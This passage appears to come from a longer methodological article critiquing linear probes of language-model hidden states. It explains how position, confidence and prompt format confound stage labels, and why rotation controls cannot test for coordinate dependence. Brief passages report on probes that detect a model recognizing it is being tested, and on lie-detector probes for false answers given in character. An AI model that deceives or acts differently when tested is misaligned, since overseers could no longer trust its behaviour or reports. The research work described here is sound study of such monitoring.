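If the score is positive, the probe assigns the label, such as "decision-like". Researchers train the probe on some labeled states and test it on others.

A probe's high accuracy on new states shows that the label can be predicted from the hidden state, but not why. Hidden states contain a lot of information unrelated to stages of processing. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every embedding, so a probe can find a token's position in the initial hidden state. The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so it must also contain the model's confidence. If a label correlates with position or confidence, a probe can predict it from those alone.

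Suppose that half of 1,000 generated tokens are labeled "stabilizing", including 90 percent of the tokens in the second half of each answer and 10 percent of those in the first half. A rule that uses only a token's position is right 90 percent of the time. A probe trained on the hidden states that reaches 92 percent accuracy is 42 points better than guessing, but only 2 points better than the position rule.

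A commenter on the July post tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using labels similar to the author's. The commenter trained classifiers on simple facts about each token, without hidden states. The number of tokens generated so far strongly predicted whether a token belonged to an early, middle or late phase. Two measures of confidence very strongly predicted labels of the "stabilizing" kind: the entropy of the next-word probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favors a few words, and the gap between the two most probable words. The type of prompt was also easier to decode from the hidden states than many of the process labels were.

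The commenter reported no figures and stressed that the author's labels might behave differently. The author agreed that such baselines were needed but had not yet run them.

### What the author's controls rule out

The author added four controls to check whether the probes were merely overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data.

| Control | Reported result | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
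| Shuffle the labels | accuracy collapsed | a chance match between states and labels |
| Replace the states with random vectors | accuracy collapsed | a probe that succeeds whatever its input |
| Shuffle the coordinates | most of the signal disappeared | depends on the procedure |
| Rotate the space | almost all of the accuracy remained | nothing, if the author retrained the probe |

Tests with shuffled labels or random vectors can't detect a label that merely tracks position in the text, because they break every link between states and labels, including any due to position. Accuracy would drop sharply in both tests even if the "stages" were only positions.

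### Why rotating the space can't change the result

The author relied most on the rotation. Because the probes still worked after it, the author concluded that the information lies in the relative geometry of the states and not in individual coordinates. That conclusion doesn't follow if the author trained a new probe on the rotated states.

A rotation multiplies every state by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves all lengths and angles, so that $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. If we rotate the probe's weights in the same way, every score stays exactly the same:

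$$(Qw) \cdot (Qx) = w^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,x = w \cdot x$$

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the label depends only on the first. The probe $w = (1, 0)$ with $b = 0$ then classifies all four states below correctly. Rotating the states by 90 degrees turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(-h_2, h_1)$.

| State | Label | Score | Rotated state | Score with the old probe (1, 0) | Score with the rotated probe (0, 1) |
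|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | decision-like | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | decision-like | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 2) | other | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | other | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The old probe now gets two of the four states wrong, but the rotated probe gets all four right, with the same scores as before. A new probe trained on the rotated states can learn the rotated probe's weights, so it must do as well as the original. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because rotating the weights doesn't change their total size. Small differences can arise if the software rescales each coordinate before training.

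In this example, a single coordinate held all the information, which is the case the author wanted to rule out, yet the retrained probe lost no accuracy. The result would be the same for any linearly decodable label, including whether a token is a comma.

Only a probe that stays fixed while the states rotate can fail, so only a fixed probe tests whether its readout depends on the original coordinates. But a fixed probe will almost certainly fail whether the information was in one coordinate or spread over hundreds, because a random rotation in 768 dimensions leaves the old weights nearly perpendicular to the ones now needed. When the commenter tried the different versions on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fixed probe could collapse, while the retrained probe and the probe rotated with the states recovered the original accuracy.

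The author reports that shuffling the coordinates destroyed most of the signal while rotation preserved it, which suggests that the two tests followed different procedures. Reordering the coordinates of every state in the same way is an orthogonal transformation, so it can't hurt a retrained probe either. In the example, swapping the two coordinates turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), and the probe (0, 1) again gives the scores 3, 2, −1 and −2. Perhaps the author shuffled each state in its own random order, or retrained the probe in only one of the tests.

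Deleting a few coordinates and retraining the probe is a better test of whether those coordinates carry the label. The commenter removed the coordinates with the largest average size, and this alone didn't erase most of the probe results. This modestly supports the author's conclusion, although a probe doesn't necessarily rely most on the coordinates with the largest values.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

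| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network probe can learn almost any tagging of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

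A control task is stricter than the shuffled labels in the forum study because it gives each word a fixed random label, which a probe can memorize and apply to new text. Shuffling gives every token a new random label, so a probe can't do better than chance on unseen tokens, however much it has memorized.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, while in real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorization.

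For stage labels, a more relevant control would assign a random label to each position in the answer and use the same assignments in every text. A high score on this control would show that a probe can easily predict the labels from position alone.

### Held-out prompts and simple baselines

If researchers assign individual tokens at random to training and test sets, neighboring tokens from the same answer end up in both, and the probe can identify the answer instead of the stage. Keeping all of an answer's tokens in the same set prevents this. Holding out a whole family of prompts, such as all the arithmetic questions, also tests whether the probe depends on the type of prompt.

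Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of split on Llama 3.1 8B. They took the hidden state at each token of a worked solution and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the answer was correct, they labeled the state "recovering". This label is based on an effect on the model's output, so its meaning is clearer than that of "decision-like". They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

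With whole questions held out, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when each probe was tested on a different task with the same type of reasoning, and to 0.65 when the type of reasoning also differed. Part of the signal carries over to new tasks, but the score on familiar tasks greatly overstates how well the probes generalize.

Testing a probe on held-out prompts does not control for token position, because positions are numbered the same way in every prompt family. A study of stages therefore also needs a baseline classifier trained only on position, answer length, prompt type and confidence, and tested on the same split. The amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds the baseline's is the part that depends on the hidden states.

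### The same problem in published studies

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The 250 questions for each kind came from a single dataset: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100 percent accurate. But a probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100 percent accurate, and the two tasks were the same because each dataset represented one kind of reasoning.

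The group then used regression to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from the question format.

The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the effect of the dataset gives the three groups the same average hidden state. The best linear probe for balanced groups with equal averages has all its weights at zero, so accuracy had to fall to about chance even if the model represented the kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove real signal. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the kind of reasoning 33.3 percent of the time, which looks wrong. Only the abduction questions had two options, so a good rule should be right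 67 percent of the time. The experiment shows that probes trained on separate datasets can't distinguish reasoning from format, but it doesn't show that only format is present.

The wording of prompts can have a similar effect. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, on models including Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. To look for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested, researchers had subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test, then measured how well the resulting direction separated new examples. Noël built 36 such directions from the same task texts, changing only the sentences that framed them.

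Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size was +0.94 with one framing and −0.82 with another. A classifier using only which words each prompt contained separated the test examples with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also scored directions built with randomly flipped labels, which carry no information about testing. They reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, partly because the method reports whichever layer does best. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, while these random-label directions averaged 0.148 or 0.206, depending on the prompt format.

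Model confidence is a common baseline for probes. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested whether a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could predict when an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, would lower the model's probability for the correct answer. They kept all versions of a problem on the same side of each split. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the entropy of the next-word probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant.

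Text features can also predict almost as well as hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether long solutions by two Qwen3 models ended in a correct answer. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence counts, reached 0.78 and 0.77. When they tried to locate the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, no single probe did better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

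Probes for lying have the same weakness. In one dataset in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the model gave true answers under its default instructions and false ones while playing a character. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on this dataset, but the instructions alone predicted every label.

Probes can outperform classifiers that use only the text, though. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes identified the aspect under test 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for strong text-only classifiers. The hidden states therefore contained information that those classifiers missed. The forum study would need a similar comparison for its stages.

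### Ambiguous prompts

In the July discussion, the author also described a new experiment with ambiguous prompts. In several models, these prompts changed the turning of the path, the cosine similarity between states, the transitions between states or a measure the author calls commitment. They didn't necessarily make the "D-state" more common, although the author had expected that they would if ambiguity made models less stable. The author concluded that how ambiguity changes the geometry of the path depends on the architecture. The author has since named Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-1B as models that commit later when a prompt is ambiguous.

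The preprint *A Runtime Trajectory Dynamics Framework for Large Language Models* defined the D-state using the model's next-word probabilities, not its hidden states. It used D for a "full bifurcation zone" and A for "hidden turbulence". Its author has since used D for the final decision and A for stable processing, so the letters don't have a settled meaning.

If the ambiguity experiment used the preprint's definition, a change in the D-state would be a change in the model's output probabilities. Ambiguous prompts could easily cause such a change because they leave more continuations open. Differences in prompt length and wording could also cause it, as they could have for the prompts that Pandey and colleagues compared.

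### Later work on the project

*Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama* groups generated tokens into regions, using measures such as the length of the hidden state, how much its path turns from token to token, and the entropy of the output. Interventions in the model changed the path but didn't reliably improve the answers.

A commenter built a similar map from 24 texts generated by TinyLlama and compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Grouping the tokens by confidence and movement alone nearly reproduced the full map, with an index of 0.85, while grouping them by hidden-state vectors alone gave 0.05. The commenter's method differed from the author's, so the original map could depend on these features in different proportions.

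The same test gave an especially clear example of token position being mistaken for a processing stage. Some measures of movement are undefined for the first one or two tokens, and the commenter had first filled these gaps with zeros. Two very clean groups appeared, one of only first tokens and one of only second tokens. Both disappeared when the commenter excluded those tokens.

The author later published a toolkit, described in *Prototype of LIMEN Runtime Audit*, under an open-source license. It computes path length, turning angles, entropy and similar measures from saved hidden states and word scores. It doesn't train probes, so it can't reproduce the July results. The author now calls it a tool for observation and says that its measurements alone don't establish reasoning, the meaning of a state or causality.
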